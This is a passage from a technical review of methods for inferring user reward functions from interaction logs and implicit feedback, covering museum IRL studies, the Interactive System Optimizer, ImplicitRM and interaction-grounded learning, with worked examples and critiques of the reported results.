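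No single limit would suit all these people, and an operator couldn't set individual limits without already knowing something about their values, because the size of a person's error depended on their value. Choosing the value with the lowest regret gave estimates that were typically off by 23% and 26% under two payment rules, and it tended to overestimate low values. Averaging over all possible values, giving more weight to those with less regret, was more accurate. This supports keeping a range of explanations instead of assuming that people made the smallest mistake consistent with their behaviour.

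These auctions were also much simpler than a search session. The payment rules were known, and the only unknown was one number per person.

If users are anonymous, the operator can't separate Cara's visits from Dan's and has to treat the log as one person who opens the guide half the time and each of the other two pages a quarter of the time. With a limit of 0.5, a reward that gives the guide 0 could then give the video up to 0.75, compared with 2/3 under separate limits. Pooling only requires users to meet the limit on average, so it never excludes a reward that separate limits would allow.

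Even accurate individual limits may not be enough when most users share a mistake. Suppose again that three quarters of users open a misleading advert 90% of the time and the rest open the helpful guide 90% of the time. The table shows which reward Kim and colleagues' selection rule would choose.

| Limits | Baseline | Selected reward favours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for everyone | Random choice | Advert, by 1 |
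| 0.5 for everyone | Random choice | Advert, by 0.56 |
| 0.1 for skilled users, 0.9 for the others | Random choice | Advert, by 0.11 |
| 0.1 for skilled users, 0.9 for the others | The less skilled users | Guide, by 1 |

Correct limits reduce the error from 1 to 0.11, but the rule still chooses the most popular option that the limits allow. A search engine that maximised the selected reward would promote the advert. The guide ranks above the advert only when the operator also uses the less skilled majority as an example of what to avoid, which requires knowing who they are.

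## Inferring a reward from unlabelled logs and redesigning the system around it

An operator who infers a reward function usually wants to use it to improve the service. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers mostly at the University of Amsterdam and Microsoft first inferred rewards from a museum's logs, then designed an algorithm that infers what users want and changes the system to provide more of it. The algorithm doesn't need rankings, a list of skilled users or limits on suboptimality.

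### Two reward functions for museum visitors

Li, de Rijke, Julia Kiseleva and Artem Grotov tested their proposal on five months of logs from an archaeological museum. The museum had interactive displays on eight topics, each with three objects that visitors could look at in any order. Visitors could enter details such as their age and language at the start. Of about 21,000 sessions, 4,694 contained both an interaction and the necessary details, 1,135 of them from children and 3,559 from adults. The other 78% were left out, and people who enter their age may behave differently from those who don't.

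A state combined the topic, the object's position among the three, and the viewing time (up to 30 seconds, 30 to 90 seconds, or longer), which gives 8 × 3 × 3 = 72 states. The action was the visitor's choice of topic. The researchers estimated the transition probabilities by counting what followed each choice, and fitted a separate maximum-entropy reward to each age group. The table gives each topic's weight and its distance from the group's average topic weight.

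| Topic | Adults | Children | Adults, relative to average | Children, relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.36 | 1.50 | +0.84 | +0.62 |
| Religion | 1.05 | 1.22 | +0.53 | +0.34 |
| Entertainment | 0.91 | 1.24 | +0.39 | +0.36 |
| Army | 0.68 | 0.46 | +0.16 | −0.42 |
| Trade | 0.42 | 0.77 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Appearance | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.18 | +0.06 |
| Death | 0.13 | 0.65 | −0.39 | −0.23 |
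| Architecture | −0.71 | 0.27 | −1.23 | −0.62 |

The researchers note that death has a higher weight for children, and suggest that children are more curious about scary things. The original weights don't support this comparison, because the overall level of the topic weights is arbitrary. Every state has exactly one topic and one object position, so adding 0.36 to every topic weight and subtracting 0.36 from every position weight leaves every state's reward unchanged. Relative to the average topic, the difference between the groups on death shrinks from 0.51 to about 0.15, and death is one of the three least rewarding topics for both.

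Comparisons within a group are safer. Adults' weights are higher for the army than for trade, and the reverse is true for children. Adults' weights for the three object positions are almost equal (0.62, 0.66 and 0.62), while children's are highest for the first (0.94, 0.71 and 0.74). The researchers attribute this to adults tending to look at all three objects, while most children look only at those in front. Looking in front may just be a habit, in which case the inferred reward includes position bias.

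The model also treats some of the visitors' decisions as chance. Visitors decided which object to look at and for how long, but in the model they choose only a topic, and the object and viewing time follow at random. If a visitor walks away from a dull object after ten seconds, the model attributes the short viewing time to chance in the museum environment rather than to the visitor's dislike of the object.

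The researchers didn't check the weights independently, either by asking visitors what they had enjoyed or by testing whether the rewards predicted new sessions, and they gave no margins of error. Even two random halves of the adult group would have produced somewhat different weights, so it isn't clear how much of the difference between the groups reflects age. The study shows, as intended, that an ordinary log can yield a separate reward function for each group, but it doesn't show that those functions are right.

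### What the Interactive System Optimizer assumes

The Interactive System Optimizer (ISO) infers a reward and then redesigns the system to increase it. Li, Kiseleva and colleagues (2019) described an early version in *Learning Data-Driven Objectives to Optimize Interactive Systems*. Li and colleagues published a fuller version in 2020, with a second set of experiments. The 2020 paper makes four assumptions about users.

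- They continue to use a system if they are getting some value from it.
- They behave in roughly the same way and share an idea of what is valuable.
- They try to get as much value as possible.
- They don't have to give feedback, but their actions are implicit signals of satisfaction or frustration.

It also assumes that the system's purpose is to serve its users, that the system is already somewhat useful and can improve gradually, and that its designer can change how it responds, apart from some compulsory steps. For example, a travel site can't confirm a hotel booking without asking for payment details.

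The first assumption about users is doubtful for search. Someone who types a fifth query about a dripping tap probably does so because the first four failed. Li and colleagues note that people stop when they are either satisfied or frustrated, so a long session could indicate success or failure. The assumption is more reasonable for a music service, where people can leave at any time and have no task to finish.

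The second conflicts with the museum study, which fitted separate rewards because children and adults seemed to want different things. Redesign makes this conflict more serious. Suppose a search engine responds to "panda" with a picture half the time and an article the other half, and three quarters of users prefer the article. A single reward function would favour the article, and a system that maximised it would never show the picture, leaving the children who prefer the picture worse off than before.

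The third is stricter than it looks. Users only have to be "approximately rational", but the algorithm's calculations use the behaviour of a perfectly rational user.

### How the algorithm works

ISO looks for the system that would be worth most to a user who made the best possible use of it:

$$T^* = \arg\max_{T}\;\max_{\pi}\;V_T^{\pi}.$$

Here $T$ is the set of transition probabilities, which describe how the system responds to each action, and $V_T^{\pi}$ is the expected return of a user who follows policy $\pi$ in that system. Each round has five steps.

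1. Infer a reward for each state from the current log.
2. Calculate the best policy for a user with this reward in the current system.
3. Swap the roles of user and system, so that the system becomes the one making choices.
4. Use reinforcement learning to find the responses that earn the most inferred reward.
5. Give users the new system, let them adapt to it, and collect a new log.

The third step needs no new data, because it rearranges the same ingredients.

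| Part of the MDP | When the user chooses | When the system chooses |
|---|---|---|
| State | The page the user sees | That page and the user's latest action |
| Action | Click, type a query and so on | The next page to show |
| What determines the next state | The system's response | The policy from step 2 |
| Reward | Inferred value of the page | The same |

Suppose someone is planning a weekend in Rome, and the system can respond with a list of hotels or an article about the city. The inferred rewards are 0.2 for the list, 0.8 for the article and 1 for booking a room. 90% of users who see the list then book a room, while users who see the article leave. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the list is worth $0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 1 = 1.01$. This is more than the article's 0.8, so the system will always show the list.

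If the inferred reward for booking had been 0.6, the list would have been worth only 0.69, and the system would always have shown the article. An error in the inferred reward can therefore have a much larger effect on a redesigned system than on a description of users, because the system always shows whichever response scores higher.

The ambiguity from uncertain outcomes also matters for redesign. Clicks on a link that leads to either a tutorial or a product page reveal only the average value of the two pages, but ISO has to decide which one to show. ISO assumes that a page has the same value however the user reached it, which helps separate the two values if other links lead to the same pages in different proportions. If no other link does, ISO can't tell from the log which page is more valuable.

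Repeated rounds could provide the missing evidence, because each one puts the same people in a new environment, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's result requires. But ISO infers the reward separately from each round's log, so it doesn't compare people's behaviour across environments.

### A simulation with 64 states

Li and colleagues first tested ISO on simulated systems with 64 states and four actions. A quarter of the states had a reward of 1 and the others had none. The "connection factor" was the number of states that could follow each state and action. ISO could change the probabilities of these next states but couldn't add new ones. They generated 40 random systems for each setting and ran ISO for 90 or 120 rounds. In each round, ISO inferred the reward by maximum-entropy IRL from 15,000 sessions of 30 to 40 steps.

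They added errors to the logs in two ways. In one test, 20% or 60% of sessions came from users who always chose the action an optimal user would be least likely to take. In the other, at each step, every user had a 20% or 60% chance of not taking the best action. For comparison, they also gave ISO sessions with exact scores, from which it could calculate the true reward.

The table shows the expected return for a user who behaves optimally.

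| Log used for the redesign | Connection factor 32 | Connection factor 8 | Connection factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original system) | 1.50 | 1.98 | 2.92 |
| Optimal users | 2.45 | 4.04 | 3.86 |
| 20% of sessions opposite to optimal | 2.52 | 3.94 | 3.83 |
| 60% of sessions opposite to optimal | 1.92 | 3.41 | 3.71 |
| 20% chance of an error at each step | 2.40 | 4.06 | 3.90 |
| 60% chance of an error at each step | 1.96 | 3.83 | 3.72 |
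| Sessions with exact scores | 4.21 | 4.21 | 4.08 |

Li and colleagues report the increase from 1.50 to 2.45 as an "improvement" of 164%. They calculate their percentages by dividing the final value by the initial value, so the actual increase is about 64%. Similarly, the 128% they report when behaviour in 60% of sessions is the opposite of optimal is an increase of 28%.

The results depend more on the connection factor than on the noise. At a connection factor of 8, unscored sessions from optimal users produced 92% of the gain that scored sessions did. At 32, they produced only 35%. Li and colleagues attribute this to a problem that grows with each round. After a redesign, most sessions pass through the same few states, so the next log contains less information about the other states and the inferred reward gets worse. This may also explain why having 20% of sessions opposite to optimal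 did no harm at 32, since their users visited other states. However, a difference of 0.07 could easily be chance.

The initial values suggest that part of the gain did not come from inferring rewards. Before any redesign, systems with 32 possible next states were worth 1.50, while those with only two were worth 2.92. Users have little control over where they end up when each action can lead to dozens of states, and more control when it can lead to only two.

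The operator of a system with a connection factor of 32 could therefore keep two randomly chosen next states for each action and remove the rest. If the simulation draws its connections at random, as it seems to, this would produce the same kind of system as a connection factor of 2. Its value would be about 2.92, which is more than ISO achieved at 32 from any unscored log. Li and colleagues didn't compare ISO with such a redesign.

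This could also explain why ISO improved the system even when most sessions were opposite to optimal. Making responses more predictable helps users even if the inferred reward is poor, as it might be if ISO fitted the majority of sessions and learned the reward backwards. Inference still clearly contributed at a connection factor of 8, because ISO reached 3.41 with 60% of sessions opposite to optimal and about 4 with optimal users, both well above 2.92.

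Other features of the test make it easier than real use. Sessions were always 30 to 40 steps long, however good the system was, so the experiment didn't test the assumption that people continue when they are getting value. The values in the table are what a perfect user could get from the redesigned system, even where the log came from users who made mistakes. Someone who errs 60% of the time might gain much less.

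The procedure would also require 1.8 million sessions, at 15,000 a round for 120 rounds. A large search engine could easily supply that many, but its users would have to adapt to 120 redesigns. Li and colleagues found that most of the improvement came in the first several rounds, so an operator could stop much sooner.

### A simulation with adversarial learning

The second experiment replaced the list of states with neural networks. Each state consisted of 50 continuous numbers, users chose from ten actions, and separate networks represented the user's policy, the system's responses and the reward. Maximum-entropy IRL wasn't practical here, so Li and colleagues used AIRL. Each round used 20,000 simulated sessions of up to 40 steps. They tested five initial systems for three rounds.

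Large changes can confuse users, so the algorithm also penalised responses that differed from the previous system's. A weaker penalty generally allowed larger improvements.

Li and colleagues ran three versions of the experiment to separate the possible sources of error. The first gave ISO the true reward and the user's real policy. The second replaced the true reward with the one from AIRL. The third also replaced the user's policy with the imitation that AIRL learns during training. The third is the most realistic because the operator needs users only to produce the log, and the system then tries out new responses on the learned imitation.

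All three versions improved the average return when the reward was a simple handwritten function based on the squares of the 50 numbers. When the reward came from a randomly initialised network, the versions that used AIRL improved the system much less, and under some settings the return fell after the first round. Li and colleagues suggest that AIRL could learn little from sessions on a random initial system. They also argue that real preferences are unlikely to be random and that companies test their systems before launch. Both points are reasonable, but a search user's preferences may be much more complicated than a sum of squares.

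The users in this experiment always behaved optimally. Li and colleagues trained them on the true reward in each new system before recording their sessions. Only the first experiment used noisy logs, and its algorithm used maximum-entropy IRL with a complete list of states. Neither experiment tested adversarial learning on noisy behaviour, though a real operator would probably face both noise and too many states to list.

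The experiment also fell outside AIRL's guarantee. The guarantee requires each action to lead to one known next state, but this system drew its responses at random around an average. AIRL can still work in such cases, but Li and colleagues reported only the returns of the redesigned systems, not how closely the inferred reward matched the true one.

### The limits that remained

Li and colleagues acknowledge that ISO needs many high-quality sessions, that real users differ, and that adversarial training may not work well on complex real behaviour. They suggest adding information about each user to the state, so that one reward function could assign different rewards for children and adults. Adding it would also multiply the number of states and leave less data for each.

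Swapping the roles creates another limit. A search engine user has only a few kinds of action, but the system can choose among an enormous number of results pages. Reinforcement learning has to search through these pages, and the log covers only a tiny fraction of them, so the reward model has to score pages unlike any that users have seen.

Li's (2020) doctoral thesis, *Optimizing Interactive Systems with Data-driven Objectives*, brings together ISO and several studies of dialogue systems. Li observes that operators usually have only interaction logs, which are probably noisy and suboptimal. For further work, Li proposes recovering rewards from noisy behaviour and using adversarial learning to infer them without actively collecting feedback.

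The dialogue studies didn't fill this gap because their rewards came from film scripts or from conversations in which people had agreed to play the assistant. Li notes that collecting such conversations requires a significant investment. They also show only how to reply, not which of a service's ordinary users were satisfied, which an operator also needs to know.

One of the thesis's experiments shows why the choice of objective matters. An adversarially trained system completed more tasks than the supervised system it extended. But crowd workers who read its conversations preferred GDPL, an earlier adversarial method, in 51 of 100 comparisons and the new system in 39. Li attributes this to unnecessary information in the new system's replies, which a count of completed tasks would not have revealed.

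Li also points out that both halves of ISO require interaction. The adversarial learner has to try out behaviour in the system, and the system has to try out responses on users. Methods that learn entirely from recorded data would avoid this, but in 2020 Li described such methods for inferring rewards as unexplored.

### Tests on real logs

No one seems to have published a test of ISO on real users. Other researchers have inferred rewards from real logs, and some have used those rewards to change what a system recommends.

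In *Generative Adversarial User Model for Reinforcement Learning Based Recommendation System*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) independently developed a similar two-stage method. They modelled a user who sees a page of items and clicks on one or none. The reward for a click depends on the item and the user's past clicks, so a listener can grow to like a singer or tire of one. They trained a generator to imitate users' clicks and a reward function to score real clicks above generated ones. They then trained a recommender to maximise this reward over many pages.

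Chen and colleagues proved that the basic form of their adversarial training, in which the generator's objective includes an entropy term, is equivalent to choosing the reward that makes the recorded clicks most likely under the Boltzmann formula, with an immediate reward in place of a long-term return. The user in this model doesn't plan ahead, even though the recommender does. Training with a different penalty, for which they proved no such equivalence, improved predictions of choices on the review site Yelp by 0.4 to 6 percentage points in three tests.

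The method did not always predict better than simpler models. On a month of clicks by 50,000 readers of a news service, its top prediction was right 42.1% of the time, compared with 41.9% for the best alternative. On a shopping dataset, it was right 52.9% of the time, compared with 61.3% for the best alternative. For three of the six datasets, the researchers had to invent the other items on the page. For example, they assumed that someone who reviewed a business on Yelp had chosen it from a list that included nearby businesses. Rewards inferred from such a choice may reflect options the user never saw.

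Chen and colleagues couldn't try their recommender on real users, so they tested it on a second user model, fitted to 1,000 readers whose data they had kept separate. With five articles per page, a recommender trained on the inferred reward achieved a reward of 25.4 under the test model and a click rate of 77%. One trained to get clicks achieved 25.2 and 78%, so inferring a reward made no clear difference. Inferring a reward helped more with fewer articles per page, raising the click rate from 68% to 74%.

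Using separate readers for training and testing guards against memorising individual users, but not against misinterpreting clicks, because the test model was the same kind as the training model. If readers often click on misleading headlines, both models will assign those headlines high reward, and a recommender that shows more of them will score better.

Google's work on driving routes comes closer to a complete cycle at scale. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* describes how to calculate the learned reward for each road segment once and store it, so that an ordinary route-finding algorithm can use it for new requests. Google's task is much simpler than ISO's, since Google changes its advice but not the roads. The researchers also trained a separate reward model for each region. Each model did worse in other regions, which suggests that a single worldwide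 reward would miss local differences. They report that Google Maps has used the method, but not whether drivers' journeys improved afterwards.

Inferred rewards can also be useful without any redesign. *Behavioral Homophily in Social Media via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses maximum-entropy IRL, including a version with neural networks, to describe what seems to motivate Reddit users based on their public actions. Reward ambiguity still matters for such a description, but an error in it doesn't change what users see.

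The most direct test of whether a reward predicts a new system's effects comes from a deployed AI assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a model to predict the probability that a user would respond to a reply with a "Love" reaction. It used the model to score ten versions of the assistant on a fixed set of prompts, then compared the versions in live experiments. The scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of Love reactions. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 would help an operator decide which version to release.

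A Love reaction is much like a thumbs-up, so this reward came from explicit feedback. The researchers report similar results for several other signals, but warn that some signals are less predictable. The test compared predicted reactions with actual ones, so it doesn't show whether people react because an answer was useful or flattering.

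## Clicks, copies, silence and replies as evidence of reward

Love reactions are rare, and most answers from an AI assistant get no rating. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1% to 3% of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Ordinary actions such as copying text are easy to collect, but it's hard to know what their absence means. Someone who asks for a letter to a landlord about a dripping tap will probably copy it if it is good. Someone who asks how to change the washer may fix the tap by following the instructions on the screen, without copying anything. An operator who counts every uncopied answer as a failure would therefore underrate the assistant's advice compared with its letters.

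### A copy requires liking and acting

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a method called ImplicitRM that treats a copy as the product of two hidden events:

$$Y = Y^{*}\,T.$$

$Y^{*}$ is 1 if the user likes the answer, $T$ is 1 if the user is inclined to act on it, and $Y$ is 1 if the log contains a copy. The answer's propensity, which is the probability that $T$ is 1, is high for letters and low for washer instructions, whether or not users like them.

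Suppose users like a certain kind of answer 60% of the time and its propensity is 0.3. ImplicitRM assumes that liking and acting are independent once the question and answer are fixed, which gives four groups.

| Group | Probability | Copied? |
|---|---|---|
| Likes the answer, disposed to act | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | Yes |
| Likes the answer, not disposed to act | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | No |
| Dislikes the answer, disposed to act | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | No |
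| Dislikes the answer, not disposed to act | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | No |

In 82% of all cases the user doesn't copy the answer, and in 42% of all cases the user likes the answer but doesn't copy it. The probability that a user liked an uncopied answer is therefore 0.42/0.82, or 0.51. Without a copy, the estimated probability that the user liked the answer falls only from 0.60 to 0.51, so silence is weak evidence that the answer failed.

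ImplicitRM learns both probabilities with two small neural networks, which take their input from the same frozen language model and estimate liking and propensity for each question and answer. Training alternates between calculating the group probabilities from the current estimates and adjusting the networks to match them. The liking network therefore learns from a target of 1 for a copied answer and 0.51 for this uncopied one. Wang and colleagues proved that if the group probabilities are correct, the liking network's training objective equals, on average, the one it would have if users had stated their opinions.

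### Why copies alone can't separate the two

The proof assumes that we already know the propensity, meaning the probability that a user copies an answer they like, but this is difficult to estimate. If users like 30% of the answers and the propensity is 0.6, the copy rate is 18%. Any other pair of values whose product is 0.18 gives the same copy rate, so the copy rate alone isn't enough to work out how often users like the answers.

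| Liking | Propensity | Copy rate | Chance that a user liked an uncopied answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.18 | 18% | 100% |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 18% | 51% |
| 0.42 | 0.42 | 18% | 30% |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 18% | 15% |
| 0.18 | 1.00 | 18% | 0% |

More data would make the 18% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which row is correct. ImplicitRM's training formulas can't identify the correct row either. They treat liking and propensity identically, so swapping the two networks' estimates leaves the fit unchanged. If both networks start with the same estimate and are free to fit each answer separately, they receive the same updates and end at the middle row, where each estimate equals the square root of the copy rate. Real networks start from slightly different random values, so they may end elsewhere, depending on those values.

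If propensity depends only on the question, an operator could use copy rates to choose between answers to the same question. For example, if users copy one answer 18% of the time and another 9% of the time, they like the first twice as often, whatever the propensity is. Comparing letters with washer instructions would still require an anchor, such as an answer that everyone is known to like, whose copy rate would equal the propensity.

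It is reasonable to assume that users copy answers they like equally at the same rate when the questions call for similar answers. The assumption can fail when one answer contains a block of code and another explains the same solution in prose, because users may copy the code more often even if they like both equally.

### ImplicitRM's results on simulated copies

Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets with explicit labels for helpfulness, overall quality or severity of harm. They turned each label into "liked" or "disliked", simulated which answers users would copy, and hid the labels during training. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true labels that the predictions explain.

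| Method | HelpSteer (helpfulness) | UltraFeedback (overall quality) | PKU-SafeRLHF (harm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating uncopied answers as disliked | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Best of 14 other methods | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Allowing for answers that users liked but didn't copy clearly helps, especially when copies are rare. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's $R^2$ was about 0.65 higher than that of the method in the first row when users copied 10% of the answers they liked, and 0.10 higher when they copied 90%. ImplicitRM's lead over the better competitors is smaller, and one of them had a lower average error on two of the three datasets.

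The simulation leaves out the problem that motivated the method, which is that users copy some kinds of liked answers more often than others. Simulated users always acted on answers they liked and acted half the time on answers they disliked, though the 50% rate has no effect on the data because acting on a disliked answer leaves no trace in the log. The researchers then hid copies at random until only a chosen share of the liked answers still had one. Every liked answer in a dataset therefore had the same chance of being recorded as copied, whether it was a letter or washer instructions.

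In another experiment, Wang and colleagues froze the propensity network, which lowered $R^2$ on the harm dataset from 0.79 to 0.65. They conclude that propensity varies between answers. But a frozen network would also do badly if it assigned the same wrong value to every answer.

A language model trained with ImplicitRM's reward gave safe responses to 93% of the harmful requests in one benchmark, compared with 84% for a model trained with a reward learned by counting uncopied answers as disliked. The simulated users in this test were designed to like harmless answers. Real users who ask for harmful instructions would presumably copy them, and the same method would then learn to reward harmful answers.

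ImplicitRM also assumes that a copy always means liking. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people click by mistake. People also copy code to test it and then find that it doesn't run. Clicks are even less reliable. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti et al., 2022) cites a study of online news in which readers clicked on articles they strongly disliked 15% of the time.

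### Finding out what a signal means by experiment

ImplicitRM depends on knowing in advance that copying is good. When a signal is ambiguous, such as a user leaving a search engine, the operator doesn't know whether it is good or bad. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) showed that, under certain assumptions, a system can learn what such a signal means by varying its own behaviour.

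In interaction-grounded learning (IGL), the system receives a context $x$, such as a query, and takes an action $a$, such as showing an answer. It can't observe the user's satisfaction $r$, which is 0 or 1, and receives only a signal $y$, such as the user leaving, a gesture or a recording of brain activity. It has to learn a policy $\pi$ for choosing actions together with a decoder $\psi$ that turns signals into estimated rewards.

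Simply maximising the decoded reward doesn't work, because a decoder that outputs 1 for every signal would win. Xie and colleagues instead maximise the advantage over a policy known to be bad, such as choosing answers at random. If the signal depends only on the reward, this advantage is

$$V(\pi,\psi)-V(\pi_{\text{bad}},\psi)=\big(V(\pi)-V(\pi_{\text{bad}})\big)\big(\mathbb{E}[\psi(y)\mid r=1]-\mathbb{E}[\psi(y)\mid r=0]\big).$$

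The left side is the difference in decoded reward, which the system can measure. On the right, $V(\pi)$ is the true share of satisfied users, and the last factor measures how well the decoder separates satisfied users from dissatisfied ones. That factor is the same for every policy, so any decoder better than chance ranks all policies correctly.

Suppose random answers satisfy 10% of users and the best policy satisfies 70%. Satisfied users leave immediately 80% of the time and dissatisfied users 30% of the time, but the operator knows none of these numbers. If leaving is good, the best policy has an advantage of 30 percentage points, because 65% of its users leave immediately, compared with 35% under random answers. If staying is good, the policy that looks best is one that satisfies nobody, and its advantage is only 5 points, because 70% of its users stay, compared with 65% under random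 answers. The system chooses the interpretation with the larger advantage, so it correctly concludes that leaving is good.

The method works because random answers usually fail. If they satisfied half of all users, the best policy could satisfy everyone and the worst nobody. Both theories would then give the same 25-point advantage, and the system couldn't tell success from failure. Xie and colleagues therefore require the bad policy to perform badly enough to prevent this, and they note that random choice between only two options never meets this requirement.

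IGL works even when the propensity is unknown. If satisfied users copy 30% of the time and dissatisfied users never do, the separating factor is 0.3, and the policy that gets more copies still satisfies more users. A low propensity only increases the amount of data needed. But the guarantee requires the propensity to be the same for every user, question and answer, and ImplicitRM's motivating examples violate this condition.

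The system also has to show some users random answers. Operators that always show their best answer don't have this data in their logs, and few would want to show random answers to medical questions.

### What the signal may depend on

Xie and colleagues' assumption fails easily. A video keeps people on a page longer than a paragraph does, even if both answer the question. Position bias has a similar effect. But Maghakian and colleagues point to a proof that no method can succeed without some assumption relating the signal to the reward.

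Later papers replaced the original assumption with weaker ones. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) lets the signal depend on the action as well as the reward, which covers the video example. Maghakian and colleagues let it depend on the user, so one person may leave when satisfied and another may stay to browse, but they assume that each person reacts to all content in the same way. They describe the problem as intractable when the signal can depend on any combination of user and content.

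Their method looks at how well a signal predicts what the system showed. Suppose a recommender shows one of ten articles at random, so each has a 10% chance of appearing. The method assumes that readers are indifferent to more than half of what they see. If a signal means indifference, learning that a reader gave it can at most double the probability of any particular article:

$$P(a\mid y,x)=\frac{P(r=0\mid a,x)\,P(a\mid x)}{\sum_{a'}P(r=0\mid a',x)\,P(a'\mid x)}\le 2\,P(a\mid x).$$

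The inequality holds because the numerator is at most $P(a\mid x)$ and the denominator is more than one half. If a certain signal raises an article's probability from 10% to 25%, the reader wasn't indifferent to it.

This still doesn't show whether the reader was pleased or annoyed. Maghakian and colleagues therefore require at least one signal that is definitely negative. They tested their method on data from an image recommender with hundreds of millions of users, who could click, like, dislike or do nothing. A version of their method with only two states, satisfied or not, received 34% more dislikes than the recommender's hand-designed reward, because it treated strong negative reactions as successes. A version that added a third state and used dislikes as the negative signal performed about as well as the hand-designed reward.

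Matching a reward that engineers tuned by hand is useful. In a separate comparison, the three-state version also led to fewer dislikes than a policy trained only on clicks (0.92 against 1.31 on the same relative scale) and slightly more clicks. But a dislike button collects explicit feedback, and an operator without one would need another action that only dissatisfied users take.

*An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Hu, Farnia and Leung, 2024) returned to the original assumption and built it into training. The decoder is trained to find a reward such that, once the reward is known, the signal depends as little as possible on the context and action. This enforces independence in the learned model, but real users may still behave differently.

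*Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) gave the first guarantees for signals that depend on the user. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extended them to conversations of several steps in which only the final answer earns a reward. It proves a bound on the total reward lost over $T$ conversations that grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, compared with $T^{2/3}$ in the single-step case. The bound on the average loss per conversation therefore shrinks slowly. Halving it takes about 16 times as many conversations, compared with 8 times for single steps.

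Interactions with several steps also create situations that can't be evaluated from any signal. If an assistant has misunderstood a request so badly that every possible reply is equally poor, users react the same way to all of them. The operator has to assign a value to these situations in advance. Zhang and colleagues suggest zero for a reply such as "I don't know".

The algorithm reached an average reward of 0.95 out of 1 on about 3,700 restaurant and film bookings. The correct actions came from existing dialogue collections. A language model generated the wrong ones, such as bookings with inaccurate details, and these are often more obvious than real mistakes.

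### Mouse movements and gaze

A user who copies nothing still moves the mouse, scrolls and looks at the screen. Chang and colleagues recruited crowd workers to ask AI assistants about topics they knew little about. Their website recorded the workers' mouse positions about ten times a second and used their webcams to estimate where they were looking. The final dataset covers 59 workers. In 695 comparisons, a worker saw answers from two models side by side and stated which was better.

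Workers tended to spend more time on the answer they preferred and to read further into it. Reward models given only the text predicted the preferred answer about 55% of the time, little better than guessing, perhaps because the answers came from strong models and rarely contained obvious errors. A model that used features of mouse and eye movements reached 64%.

| Information available to the reward model | Accuracy |
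|---|---|
| Text only | 55% |
| All features of text, mouse and gaze | 60.7% |
| Selected features without the mouse | 60.9% |
| Selected features without gaze | 62.7% |
| Selected features | 64.2% |

The 64% is probably too high. Chang and colleagues selected the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons they later used to test the model. Some features may have been selected because they happened to fit those comparisons. Without this selection, accuracy was 60.7%, which is a more cautious estimate of what the signals add.

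Mouse movements were more useful than gaze, and websites can record them without a camera. Much of their value seems to come from scrolling. The mouse position closely followed the worker's gaze in long answers, but the two were only weakly related in short ones, where the model relied more on gaze.

The researchers then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the other less likely. An AI judge scored the results from 1 to 10. Training on predictions based on text raised the average score by 0.12, and training on predictions that also used mouse data but not gaze raised it by 0.35. Adding gaze reduced the gain to 0.19, although it had made the reward model more accurate. Training on the workers' stated preferences raised the score by only 0.11. Chang and colleagues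 attribute that weak result to having no measure of the workers' confidence, since the training method gave more weight to confident predictions.

These signals still depend on ratings, because the reward model learned what the movements meant from the workers' stated preferences. An operator could collect such labels from a small group and apply the model to everyone else, but a purely passive method excludes that kind of calibration. The workers also had to spend at least 90 seconds on each task and knew that a camera was tracking them, so they probably read differently from someone who wants to stop a leak.

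The model is also limited as a reward function because it needs a record of someone reading the answer, so it can't score an answer that nobody has seen.

### Learning from the next message

Users of AI assistants often say what was wrong with a response. A reply such as "I said yes or no only" identifies the mistake much more precisely than the fact that the user didn't copy the response. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) use such replies without sorting them into praise and criticism or training a separate reward model.

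They rely on the fact that a language model can often correct its answer once it has seen the user's reply. Let $x$ be the conversation so far, $y$ the model's answer and $o$ the user's next message. The method gives the model $x$ again, adds $o$ as a message from the future that should guide the answer, and calculates how likely the model would now be to write each token of its original answer. The learning signal for token $i$ is

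$$A_i = \ln\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})},$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it. In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, and the model answers yes but adds a short explanation. The user then complains. Suppose the first token of the explanation had a probability of 0.4 before the model saw the complaint and 0.1 afterwards. Then $A_i=\ln(0.1/0.4)=-1.39$, and training makes that token less likely in similar situations. The "yes" might keep nearly the same probability, so training would leave it alone.

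If the next message is unrelated, such as an arithmetic question after a request for an email, the two probabilities should be almost equal. Kleine Buening and colleagues found signals close to zero in a set of such examples. The method can therefore ignore many changes of subject without anyone labelling them.

### The link to a hidden reward

Kleine Buening and colleagues also connect this signal to the user's reward function, under two idealised assumptions. First, users choose their next message in a Boltzmann-rational way, so that

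$$p(o\mid x,y)\propto p(o\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y,o)\big),$$

where $r(x,y,o)$ is the reward of continuing the conversation with $o$. Second, a model that has seen $o$ updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule:

$$\pi(y\mid x,o)\propto\pi(y\mid x)\,p(o\mid x,y).$$

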